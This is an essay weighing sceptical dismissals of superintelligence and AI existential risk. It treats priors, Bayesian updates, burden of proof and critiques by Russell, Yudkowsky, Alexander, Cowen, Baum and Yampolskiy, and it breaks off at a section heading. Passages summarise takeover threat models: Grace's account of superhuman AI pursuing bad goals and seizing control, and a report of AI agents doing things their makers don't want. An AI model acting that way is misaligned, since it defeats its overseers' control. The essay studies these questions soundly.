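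Earlier forecasts of AI are a class that bears directly on the date. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan says that researchers and futurists have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since at least the mid-20th century, and that the date keeps slipping.

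Simon was badly wrong, and his successors' record should make anyone doubt a confident date. But we can estimate how much doubt it justifies. Laplace's rule of succession says that if something has failed to happen in n periods of equal length, and you know nothing else about it, then

chance that it happens in the next period = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

Researchers founded the field at a conference at Dartmouth in 1956 and have worked on it for seven decades without any agreed success at human-level AI. Given that record, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success in the next decade at 1 in 9, or about 11 percent. The rule crudely assumes that every decade has the same unknown chance of success, and the figure for superintelligence should be lower than for human-level AI. Even so, a long run of failures doesn't by itself bring the probability anywhere near zero.

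A commenter on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* gets a much lower prior by pointing out that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so each has a very small chance. Counting transformations of the whole world gives an even lower prior. MIRI cites the economist Robin Hanson, who lists four: the evolution of animal minds, the evolution of humans, agriculture and industry. Only the last two fall within the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed, which is two in 30,000 decades, or 1 in 15,000. The prior for the next ten years is therefore either about 11 percent or less than a hundredth of 1 percent, depending on what the sceptic counts.

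### What evidence does to a low prior

The lowest of these figures falls further if we assume that only one in ten such transformations would come from superintelligent machines. The prior for a decade picked at random is then 1 in 150,000. Most people would happily ignore a probability that low.

Now add the fact that this decade has computers. If superintelligence arrives in some decade, that decade certainly has computers. If it doesn't, a decade picked at random has them only about 8 times in 30,000, since nobody had a digital computer before the 1940s. By Bayes's rule,

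odds after the evidence = (1 ÷ 149,999) × (1 ÷ (8 ÷ 30,000)) ≈ 1 ÷ 40

which is a credence of about 2.4 percent. One dull and undisputed fact has multiplied the odds by 3,750. The prior was tiny mainly because it covered nearly 300,000 years in which people had no machine that could calculate, and nobody thinks we are still in that position.

Next, suppose a reader judges the last two years of AI progress to be four times as likely if superintelligence arrives within a decade as if it doesn't. The odds rise to 1 to 10, or about 9 percent. Multiplying again for each benchmark would double-count the evidence, because scores on different tests rise together. These numbers are invented, so a sceptic can reach a lower probability by changing them. If only one transformation in a hundred would come from superintelligent machines, the same two steps give about 1 percent.

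So Williams's principle holds in the sense that a low prior takes a lot of evidence to overcome. But that evidence may already exist, and some of it may be too familiar to seem extraordinary. A sceptic therefore needs to weigh the evidence as well as the prior.

### Arguments that you can't check

Another defence is that most people should ignore the arguments for superintelligence, even though some sound strong. Scott Alexander set out this defence in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on Slate Star Codex. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around collisions and near misses between planets, and Velikovsky seemed obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He escaped only when he read other crackpots, who were about as persuasive but contradicted one another. For example, Noah's Flood could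 not be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he would believe anything about ancient history, so he now accepts what professors of archaeology tell him and declines to hear arguments against it.

He justifies this with Bayes's rule. If a false argument would sound just as convincing to you as a true one, then finding it convincing is no evidence that it's true, and you should keep your prior. He thinks this is the right policy for most people most of the time, since otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything. He thinks responsible doctors do much the same when they ignore exciting new studies, many of which will turn out to be wrong, until a long series of trials has confirmed them. He acknowledges that if something everybody believes is false, only people who do listen to strange arguments will find out.

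The arguments about superintelligence seem to fit the policy well. They are long and mostly verbal, very clever people have spent decades refining them, and they lead to opposite conclusions. *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* describes a sectarian quarrel between people who think language models are about to gain godlike powers and bring a golden age, and people who think the models will gain the same powers and exterminate us. At least one of these groups is wrong about the outcome. But both expect the powers, so their quarrel doesn't discredit the forecast of those powers in the way that Velikovsky's rivals discredited him.

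The policy also doesn't justify certainty that a claim is false. Alexander says that when someone offers him a good argument about the Bronze Age, he refuses to admit "even the slightest possibility" that they are right. But by his own reasoning, the argument is no evidence either way, so it should leave his prior probability unchanged, not lower it to zero. The policy also applies only to arguments, which can persuade because the person making them is eloquent. Someone who refuses to read another essay about superintelligence can still look at results that don't depend on eloquence, such as a computer-checked proof or a score on a test that models failed six months ago.

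Alexander's solution was to trust the experts, which works when they agree. Almost no archaeologist believes Velikovsky, for example. But AI experts disagree, so a layperson who defers to them will end up unsure. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for helping develop the field, said on television in September 2026 that a chance of more than 10 percent that AI wipes out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable". Yann LeCun thinks that language models won't even reach human-level intelligence.

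### Limited time and the burden of proof

Even someone able to check an argument may not have the time. Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who gets emails every day from cranks about quantum mechanics and about P = NP, the unsolved question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. If finding the mistake in each takes an hour, he can't answer them all and do his job. He needs a filter, and any filter quick enough to be useful will sometimes reject a correct proof. Lack of time is a good reason not to read an argument, but it isn't evidence about whether the argument is correct. Aaronson was working on AI safety at OpenAI at about that time, so he evidently didn't dismiss this subject.

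Sceptics also say that whoever makes an extraordinary claim has to prove it. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* finds an unspoken version of this view among machine-learning researchers: things will go well by default, and nobody needs to change anything until there is overwhelming evidence to the contrary. But institutions don't always put the burden of proof on the person who raises the alarm. They place it according to which mistake would be worse, not which claim sounds odd. A criminal court makes the prosecution prove guilt because the court most wants to avoid convicting an innocent person. A drug regulator makes the company prove that a new drug is safe because approving a harmful drug would be worse than rejecting a safe one.

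Besides, both sides make large claims. Someone who says nobody will build superintelligence this century is making a confident prediction about more than seventy years of research, much of it by people who haven't been born yet. An appeal to the burden of proof can also hide whether the sceptic's opinion is about AI or about which risks to ignore. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that when philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, it is usually unclear whether they think the probability is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't.

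### Science fiction, religion and the rest

Most dismissals that people meet are shorter than any of this. Perhaps the most common is "science fiction". Cegłowski calls the computer that takes over the world a "staple scifi trope", which would be true however likely such a takeover was. But in the next sentence of his talk, published on his site Idle Words, he says that enough people believe in it that we have to take them seriously. He then lays out Bostrom's premises fairly and finds some of them easy to accept. Before industry, he says, anyone who saw a cheetah might have thought that nothing could go faster, but a motorcycle does. He likewise sees no prior reason to think that human intelligence is anywhere near the limit. His objections come later, and several of them bear on likelihood or harm. For example, he argues that children need years among other people before they become intelligent,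 so a machine might not develop quickly either. MIRI answers that the program AlphaGo was about two years old when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, who was 33.

An essay in Prospect from October 2026 traces the fear of intelligent machines back to *Frankenstein* and a Czech play of 1920, and quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, on the danger of building regulation around a "future fantasy". The essay describes its real counter-argument as "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". That comes close to offering no reason to think superintelligence unlikely, but the essay does offer some. It recalls early forecasts that failed, calls AGI an arbitrary collection of abilities, and holds that the real successes have come from models that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That last claim was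 a decent argument a few years ago, but it is much weaker now that the model with the top score on the ARC-AGI-3 games also solves nearly all of Epoch's hardest mathematics problems.

"It's a religion" is a slightly better remark, because it can serve as shorthand for a reference class. Cegłowski says that belief in superintelligence really is "a form of religion", with a God you build yourself and the hope of living for ever. Newport writes of an "evangelical conviction" among people who had imagined rogue AI for years and who, when ChatGPT appeared, began asking what would happen when superintelligence came, rather than if it came. If people believe something because it comforts them or makes them important, their belief is weak evidence that it is true. But as MIRI points out, religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and you have to look at the results to find out which of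 them can. ChatGPT was also evidence, so Newport's story fits people who were simply responding to it.

One writer on The Deep Dish, who once feared AI and now finds the fears silly, is embarrassed by fellow sceptics who rely on such remarks. The writer calls the remarks "Bulverisms", after C. S. Lewis's word for explaining how somebody came to be wrong without first showing that they are wrong.

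O'Sullivan's main charge is that the warnings are marketing. He calls it "politics masked as predictions" when the head of OpenAI warns about AI while racing to build it, and he thinks the whole business is really about profit. The charge surely has some truth, and it is a reason to discount what the company says, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Turing and Good had nothing to sell. The risk researcher Seth Baum has also warned that companies might do the opposite and spread doubt about superintelligence to protect their profits.

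Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* treats the motive more carefully. It points out that a slowdown would suit the leading companies by preserving their lead just before they sell shares to the public. But it does not dismiss the warnings "outright or reflexively", because AI agents frequently do things that their makers didn't predict and don't want.

O'Sullivan's essay makes one argument about likelihood, which is that the predicted date keeps slipping. He uses it mainly to explain why the forecast is useful to those who make it, because twenty years is near enough to justify investment now and far enough away to put off being held to account. For him the "fundamental question isn't whether AGI is coming" but who gains when we believe it is, so citing the essay as a case for a low probability would be a mistake. He even observes that the prophecy draws money and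 young researchers towards AGI, which, if he is right, makes superintelligence more likely.

He also complains that superintelligence distracts from present harms, such as software that dictates the movements of warehouse workers, or the trauma of people paid to label violent images. These harms are real, but they would exist whether superintelligence were ten years away or impossible, so they aren't evidence for either. MIRI thinks that attention to one kind of danger will probably draw attention to the others, while O'Sullivan thinks governments have already applied their strictest rules to the speculative risks. Whoever is right, a person with a limited budget has to choose which harms to work on, and they can't choose sensibly without some estimate of how likely each one is, which the complaint doesn't include.

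The science fiction writer Ted Chiang similarly wrote that the real danger is runaway capitalism, which the superintelligent machines in these stories closely resemble. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) grants the resemblance, and adds that evolution and electoral politics pursue their own goals just as relentlessly. Resemblance to something that exists is, if anything, a small reason to think such a system is possible.

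*Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (Montgomery, 2023) reports that in 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison conveys that Ng thought the problem was remote, but it doesn't include his reasons. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he says that evil AI may be hundreds or thousands of years off and that he wouldn't know how to work on it productively. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he adds that AI was still very limited and that almost all its economic value came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled.

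The point about limited systems passes the test, since such systems were more to be expected in 2015 if superintelligence was centuries away. It is weaker now, because today's models learn mostly from unlabelled text and their own trial and error, and they are far less limited. The point about having nothing useful to do doesn't bear on how likely superintelligence is, but it is a good reason for one person to work on something else, and Ng seems to have meant it that way. Fortune (2016) reports that he didn't object to committees studying the question but didn't want to sit on one. He remains a sceptic, and *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which he later submitted to a US Senate forum, calls the fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped".

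His comparison has another weakness. Settlers on Mars would see overcrowding coming for generations. Good and Thorstad disagree about whether people would have that much warning of superintelligence, and by making the comparison he sides with Thorstad without saying so.

### Who can afford to be brief

Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* describes the position of someone with a job and small children who hears that some intelligent people take the danger seriously and others consider it hysterical nonsense. They can reasonably decide not to look into it further, since few of their decisions depend on the answer and an evening's reading might only leave them agreeing with whichever writer they read last. They can say that they haven't looked into it, but they can't reasonably call it nonsense, because they haven't done the work needed to judge it. A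 student choosing a career has more at stake and should look a little harder.

Public intellectuals are in a different position because other people rely on them. A layperson can safely practise learned helplessness only if somebody else has checked the arguments, and will often assume that a famous scientist or columnist has. A one-line dismissal from a public intellectual is fine if the reasons are available somewhere and still hold. Cegłowski gave his reasons in his 2016 talk. In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended the talk to new readers, including the line that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers" and completely inaccessible to experiment. When Cegłowski said this, MIRI agreed that the difficulty of testing predictions was a huge problem. METR and others now run experiments on advanced AI, so a writer who repeats the line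 ought to check whether it is still true.

Officials have even less time than columnists. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* points out that people with the power to regulate can give a subject far fewer hours than people who work on policy full time. But officials can ask others to study it for them. No general had to follow the calculation about burning nitrogen before the test in New Mexico, because Bethe and his colleagues had done it. An official may likewise dismiss superintelligence in a sentence if staff or outside advisers have examined the arguments recently and can give their reasons when asked. The advisers should include sceptics. The same article argues that people who consider AGI inevitable invented much of the vocabulary of AI policy, and that anyone who talks differently sounds like an outsider. An official who hears only that vocabulary may never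 encounter Thorstad's argument about diminishing returns, which staff could check, and may have no reply to the warnings except to call them "science fiction".

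## How AI risk researchers have judged these dismissals

AI risk researchers have heard their concerns called "science fiction" for years, and some have written about these dismissals. They accuse sceptics of denial, of forecasting without a model, of mistaking ignorance for safety, and sometimes of serving vested interests. These researchers also have a stake in the matter, since nobody would need their work if superintelligence were safe to ignore, so their accusations should be checked as carefully as the dismissals.

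### Russell and the superhuman robots

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, devoted a chapter of his 2019 book *Human Compatible* to the objections he hears when he tells technical audiences about the risk. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes his classification of them. Some people deny that the problem can be real. Others deflect, accepting that it is real but saying nobody should try to solve it, because it is insoluble or because other things matter more. A third group proposes an instant solution. Russell says some denials are little better than wishful thinking, "while others are more substantial".

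This classification sorts objections by their conclusions, so a careful argument that superintelligence is centuries away counts as denial, just as wishful thinking does. Russell's account of deflection also assumes part of what he wants to prove, that the risk is not negligible. He makes people sound absurd for finding "more important things to focus on than the end of civilization", but someone who puts the chance of that end at one in a billion could sensibly work on malaria.

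In September 2016, a panel of seventeen people, most of them AI researchers, published the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). According to its *Overview*, there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell objected that the panel gave no argument for calling such robots probably impossible.

Russell is right that the panel doesn't follow its claim about the robots with an argument. Just before the claim, the panel says that AI is already improving daily life, and just after it, that AI could make driving safer and help children learn. Both could be true whether or not superintelligence was coming. Later, the panel says that AI systems are specialised and that each application takes years of research and careful construction. That was a reason to expect general AI to arrive late, but the panel didn't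 connect it with the robots, and such a reason couldn't show that anything was impossible. It is also out of date, now that single models do well at many tasks.

In the panel's defence, the sentence contrasts the robots with those "in the movies", so the panel may have meant machines like the Terminator, not every kind of superhuman AI. The report was about a typical North American city in 2030, and a remark about what is possible at all went well beyond that. In the executive summary, which Wladawsky-Berger (2016) quotes, the panel said only that it found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". According to an article reposted by Gotcha!, Russell agreed with that when a reporter asked him, though he wondered whether the report was too rosy. In the same article, the physicist Max Tegmark called the claim about superhuman robots controversial. Russell's complaint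 is fair, but it concerns one careless sentence, not the panel's main finding, which he shared.

### Forecasting without a model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, says in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that most experts who call AGI distant have no model of what would come before it. After a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them from the audience to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do with AI in the next two years.

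After a silence, two panellists answered, more tentatively than they had spoken before. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named a high score on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret, such as "it" in "the trophy won't fit in the case because it is too big". Programs were getting 50 to 60 percent of them right, and the panellist was confident that they wouldn't reach 80 or 90 percent in two years. Within months, a new method had reached about 70 percent.

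Yudkowsky argues that anyone who knows what will be impossible in ten years should also know some things that will be impossible in two. That is true, but he asked for the *least* impressive impossible thing, which is much harder to name. A sports fan can be sure that nobody will run a marathon in an hour by 2036 and still have no idea what the record will be in 2028. So the panel's silence doesn't show that they had no grounds for thinking AGI was far away. The question is still a good one to ask a sceptic, because other people can check the answer.

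Yudkowsky also cites two famous misjudgements. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky says the date of an invention depends on the people who know most, so everyone outside the leading project has even less chance of seeing it coming. He adds that researchers judge how far off AGI is by how hard their work feels with this year's tools. He estimates that in 2017 one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

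Neither forecast was as foolish as it sounds. Fermi's 90 percent is presumably the same estimate he gave Rabi, when he called a 10 percent chance remote. Things with a 10 percent chance happen one time in ten. As for Wright, a commenter on the essay points out that if you roll a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, you should expect to need twenty more rolls before every roll, including the last. In the same way, if an invention has a 2 percent chance of arriving each year, the expected wait is fifty years, and it stays at fifty years until the invention arrives. Someone who said "fifty years" the day before would have made no mistake. But they would also have to accept that

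chance of arrival within n years = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is about 18 percent for ten years and 33 percent for twenty. A person who expects to wait fifty years for AGI may therefore have good reason to think about the next ten.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AGI is imminent. He says that most talk of AGI being near isn't based on a model either, and that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right.

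The title of Yudkowsky's essay comes from his explanation of why nobody acts. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people are more afraid of looking foolish than of the fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it lets everyone leave without embarrassment. He thinks there will never be one for AGI, because people will always be able to argue about the signs.

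His own discussion shows that some of that arguing can be reasonable. When a machine does something impressive, we learn partly that the task was easier than it looked. He thinks we learned more about chess than about progress towards AGI when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Sceptics can say the same about many of the barriers AI has overcome since.

Yudkowsky has less evidence for his claim that experts call AGI distant because it is the respectable thing to say. He cites a survey in which AI researchers estimated that automating all occupations would take 121 years, while those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people estimated only 44. He attributes the gap to social pressure, but commenters pointed out that the first group had already been asked when a series of individual jobs would be automated, which may have made their final estimate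 later. Yudkowsky also assumed that an AI would not seem clever in conversation until it was an AGI. Five years later, many people found ChatGPT clever, but few of them thought it was an AGI.

### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, names another kind of dismissal, the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to say that a situation is completely uncertain and conclude that it will therefore be fine. He says people reasoned like this about AI timelines for years. Because nobody knew when AGI would come, they treated it as far away, although an unknown date could also be soon.

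He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution (the "MR" in the title). In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) points out that when printing and fossil fuels were new, nobody foresaw what they would lead to. He thinks AI is no easier to predict, and that we should respond to forecasts of catastrophe with "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He calls existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine".

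Cowen does expect great upheaval, though, some of it bad. He supports work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and has paid for some of it. His main reason for going ahead with AI is that he thinks the calm most living Americans have known is ending either way, so rejecting AI would not bring that calm back and might leave China with the lead. Alexander quotes him on the upheaval but leaves out the alignment work and this argument. The argument may be a bad one, but it doesn't conclude that AI is safe from the fact that we don't know what will happen.

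The passage about distant possibilities is much closer to one. Extinction could happen in many different ways, so it is not a specific scenario. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely futures and humanity dies out in thirty of them. Extinction then has a 30 percent chance, even though each future has only a 1 percent chance. Alexander makes a similar point by imagining an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion or buy some uranium. Someone who lists a hundred such possibilities could say that the chance of being killed is only 1 percent, and could lower it further by thinking of more.

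Alexander doesn't think a base rate would save Cowen's argument, because someone would still have to argue for which comparison to use. One could say that humans have made about a hundred major inventions since they began farming and that none of them killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. One could also say that whenever a cleverer human species appeared, it wiped out the one before, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. This second comparison relies on a rough account of human evolution, in which some species may simply have turned into others.

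A commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk, AI, and the Inevitable Turn in Human History* notes that real uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. That seems right, and it is as much a problem for people who are nearly certain of disaster as for people who dismiss it.

Alexander's own rule for total ignorance doesn't work either. He says that someone with no idea whether a statement is true should give it a probability of 50 percent. But then someone with no idea when superintelligence will arrive would have to give a 50 percent chance to its arriving by 2050 and the same chance to its arriving by 2100, which leaves no chance that it arrives in between. The answer depends on how the question is divided up, which was also the problem with counting the aliens' motives. Alexander's estimate that AI has a 33 percent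 chance of causing human extinction doesn't come from this rule. He says he has thought about the question a lot, but he doesn't explain in the post how he got the number.

Cowen's demand for a better argument is more reasonable. According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), people worried about AI need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce a risk that is "far from certain". The second point is about what a government should do, and a person could agree with it while thinking superintelligence quite likely.

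Alexander has also defended people whose warnings keep coming too early. On the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), he imagines a patient who wants to take 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. The doctor warns that nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. Suppose the patient keeps adding 100 milligrams, and the doctor knows that some dose up to 1,000 is fatal but not which. The first dose has a 1 in 10 chance of being the fatal one. If the first five are safe, the chance for the sixth is 1 in 5, so the danger has doubled even though the doctor has seemed wrong five times.

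This is the reverse of Laplace's rule, under which every decade without AGI makes AGI in the next decade less likely. The doctor's risk rises because he or she knows a fatal dose lies ahead. A sceptic who doubts that AI has anything like a fatal dose can reasonably take some comfort from each new model that does no great harm.

### Doubt as a political tool

In 2018 Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked whether doubt about superintelligence could be used to make regulation seem premature. Tobacco companies set out to do this in the 1950s, as evidence grew that smoking causes cancer, by persuading officials and the public that the science was unsettled. Other industries later did the same with acid rain and global warming. Baum distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which people express to understand a subject better, from politicised scepticism, which they express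 for some other purpose, though a single statement can be both.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018) summarises Baum's finding that people sometimes use scepticism about superintelligence politically, but far less than they use scepticism about climate change. Baum accepts that much of it appears to be honest. Sceptics weren't paying for advertising campaigns, and they seldom attacked their opponents personally. One exception was the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, whose article about his own poll of AI researchers included a quotation likening Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni later apologised.

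Baum thinks academics who remember past "AI winters" may play superintelligence down to protect their field's reputation and funding. Grand promises in AI's early decades led to disappointment and then to funding cuts, including those in Britain after James Lighthill's critical 1973 report.

Baum expects the tobacco strategy could work very well if companies tried it. Many of the people who understand AI best are the ones building it, and he compares this to having the scientists who cultivate tobacco study whether it causes cancer. Uncertainty about AI is also harder to resolve than uncertainty about climate change, which rests on fairly simple physics. Some of the companies also run the search engines and social networks where people would read about the dispute.

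Baum suggests warning honest sceptics that others may exploit what they say, and talking to companies before they settle on a strategy. He wants researchers to work towards a consensus and then publicise it. When they correct a false claim, he advises them to focus on the truth, because repeating the falsehood can reinforce it. In another paper, which Yampolskiy quotes, Baum suggests that superintelligence threatens people's self-worth, and that they accept unwelcome information more readily once their self-worth has been strengthened.

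Most of this advice is harmless, but correcting a false claim requires knowing which claims are false. Scientists had strong evidence about smoking, whereas Baum says that there is no consensus on superintelligence and that the sceptics may be right. If they are, bolstering people's self-worth until they accept the prospect of superintelligence would lead them to believe something false. Baum also guesses at motives, suggesting that Steven Pinker may be sceptical because it suits his larger story of human progress. He admits that Pinker's motives are undocumented, and the same reasoning could cast suspicion on almost anyone with a theory of history.

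Baum acknowledged that companies might instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation. O'Sullivan now accuses OpenAI of something similar. Companies may well have selfish reasons for both alarm and reassurance, in which case we can't tell from their motives which is justified.

### Two surveys of scepticism

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, lists more than thirty objections and sorts them into six categories: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Only about half a dozen are about whether or when superintelligence will arrive, among them that it is too far off, that there is no obvious path to it and that it is impossible. Most of the others are about harm or what to do about it, such as the objection that we could always turn the machine off. Much of what people call scepticism about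 superintelligence is therefore compatible with expecting it soon.

He adapts a definition of climate change denial to define AI risk denial as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus. He thinks the term fits people who deny any risk from existing systems. For superintelligence he prefers "skepticism", because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not exist. The distinction is sensible, but he doesn't keep to it. Just after introducing the deniers, he gives the example of a 2009 panel of the main American association for AI. Its members may have been wrong to remain sceptical, but they had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, and he complains that other sceptics skip such reading.

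He also tends to answer a different question. When people say superintelligence is hundreds of years away, he replies that making it safe may take even longer, and that it might arrive sooner than they expect. Those are reasons to start work now, but they don't show that the estimate of hundreds of years is wrong.

Yampolskiy also treats experts inconsistently. He discounts non-experts as well as most AI researchers, on the grounds that knowing how to build AI isn't the same as knowing how to make it safe. He says an expert on cement needn't know where to put a building's emergency exits. But that expert may well know whether the building can be put up, and AI researchers are likewise the obvious people to ask whether anyone can build a superintelligence. Yampolskiy classes the objection that most of them aren't worried among "biased objections". Yet to support taking the risk seriously,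 he cites a "broad consensus" in the AI safety community and beyond, with open letters as proof.

In a later, longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion" and "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". They have no heading for sound objections. They also promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later say that they can't in good faith comment on whether a sceptic has an ulterior motive.

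AI risk researchers have given some good answers to these dismissals. They point out that people can prepare for some things that are hard to predict. Ng compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and they reply that a better analogy is a plan to move the human race there without considering what people would breathe. Their analogy is better because companies are already spending heavily on more capable AI, whereas nobody was moving billions of people to Mars.

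AI risk researchers are less convincing when an objection has some force. The computer scientist Michael Littman said that designing safety mechanisms for AGI was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. The survey answers that researchers, including one of its authors, have published a great deal of safety work. The existence of that work doesn't settle Littman's doubt about whether the mechanisms would suit machines that nobody had designed yet.

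Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, argued that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of events, any one of which might fail to happen. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call this incorrect because AI already does harm. But Shermer is just multiplying probabilities, as with the three factors in P(great harm by T). However, he gives no numbers, and the result depends on them. Ten steps that each have a 90 percent chance, given the ones before, have a 35 percent chance of all happening. If each has a 50 percent chance, the figure is about 0.1 percent. Shermer would also have to show that a scenario that fails at one step can't reach the same end by another route.

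### Are the critics any better?

"Denialism" usually means refusing to accept something that is well established. It may be a fair word for someone who still says that AI can't do research mathematics. But using it for doubts about superintelligence treats the question as settled and encourages people to diagnose the doubter instead of answering the doubt. A sceptic may well be biased, embarrassed or badly read and still be right. The writer on The Deep Dish accused fellow sceptics of "Bulverism" for explaining away the other side like this. Risk researchers sometimes do it too, though at least some of them have noticed. A LessWrong post, *Rationality Is Not Reversed Irrationality*, attributes Cowen's dismissal to a flinch from fear, but warns that simply concluding he is irrational can also be a flinch.

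Sceptics also complain that risk researchers dismiss them. Eryk Salvaggio argues in Tech Policy Press that AI safety needs sceptics, and compares attending a conference on AGI to attending a church service for someone else's faith. People there who raise doubts apologise for sounding like sceptics and insist that they aren't. Anyone who demands that the others recognise AGI as implausible may be told that this is unhelpful. Salvaggio thinks the people involved are mostly friendly, well-meaning and sincere. His own doubts rest partly on his work as an artist who explores AI's glitches. He attributes many apparent improvements in AI to better presentation, but that can't explain a proof that passes a computer check. Even if he is wrong about the technology, he could be right about how the meetings treat doubters.

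In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, for example, one reader said that people at MIRI automatically assume AI will overtake humans very quickly, and asked for evidence. Other readers voted the comment below zero. But someone replied with an argument and a reading list, and another reader objected to the voting, saying that many people on the site think newcomers should already know this when plenty don't.

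It is harder to correct for how people come to work on AI risk. Imagine that a thousand people study the arguments and a hundred are convinced. If those hundred take jobs in AI safety and the rest do something else, a survey of the field will show that everyone is convinced, although nine in ten of the people who studied the arguments were not. The field would be nearly unanimous whether or not the arguments were any good, so its unanimity is very weak evidence for them. The same goes for companies that set out to build AGI, since few people who think it is impossible will apply to work there. This doesn't make the field's arguments wrong, and people who spend years on a subject do learn things about it. But outsiders should judge the arguments and the data rather than go by how many people in the field are convinced.

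Some people who work on AI risk argue against the field's own case. One of them, Katja Grace, who helped run the survey that Yudkowsky cites, has published a long list of holes in the standard argument, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022). In her summary of that argument, superhuman AI systems would probably pursue goals, those goals would probably be bad for humans, and the systems would be able to take control. She finds gaps at every stage, though she says that some may be fillable and that other people may already have filled them in work she hasn't read.

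One gap Grace identifies concerns the claim, which she attributes to Yudkowsky, that human values are fragile. If someone listed them all but left out one, such as boredom, a machine following the list might fill the future with a single pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace replies that a face without a nose looks just as wrong, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never leave out the nose. People make this kind of mistake when they work from memory, but a machine that learned human values from enough examples might not.

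Another gap is the step from intelligence to power. Like Chollet, Grace thinks people owe most of what they can do to the culture they share. A genius in the Stone Age might have spent all day fetching a pot of water, whereas an average person today can order drinks from across the world. So an AI somewhat cleverer than any human wouldn't necessarily be more powerful than human society. Grace admits that AI systems may be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at working together, which would make this argument less reassuring.

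For most of the gaps, she describes what the world might look like if the gap mattered, so that readers can compare this with what happens. In one description, most customers want systems like the language models of 2022, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. This description fits less well now that companies have built agents that work towards a goal over many steps.

Grace's list gives more support to sceptics who expect superintelligence to be harmless than most of the dismissals that risk researchers complain about. It offers very little to those who think superintelligence will never arrive, because she starts by supposing that somebody has built it.

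## The dispute between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

Grace says she is leaving aside whether anyone will build a superintelligence. In the dispute between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander in the autumn of 2026, that question repeatedly gets mixed up with whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, and arguments get mixed up with insults. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks Pinker has been mocking people who fear AI instead of answering them. Pinker says he has been giving reasons all along.

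### Eight years of argument

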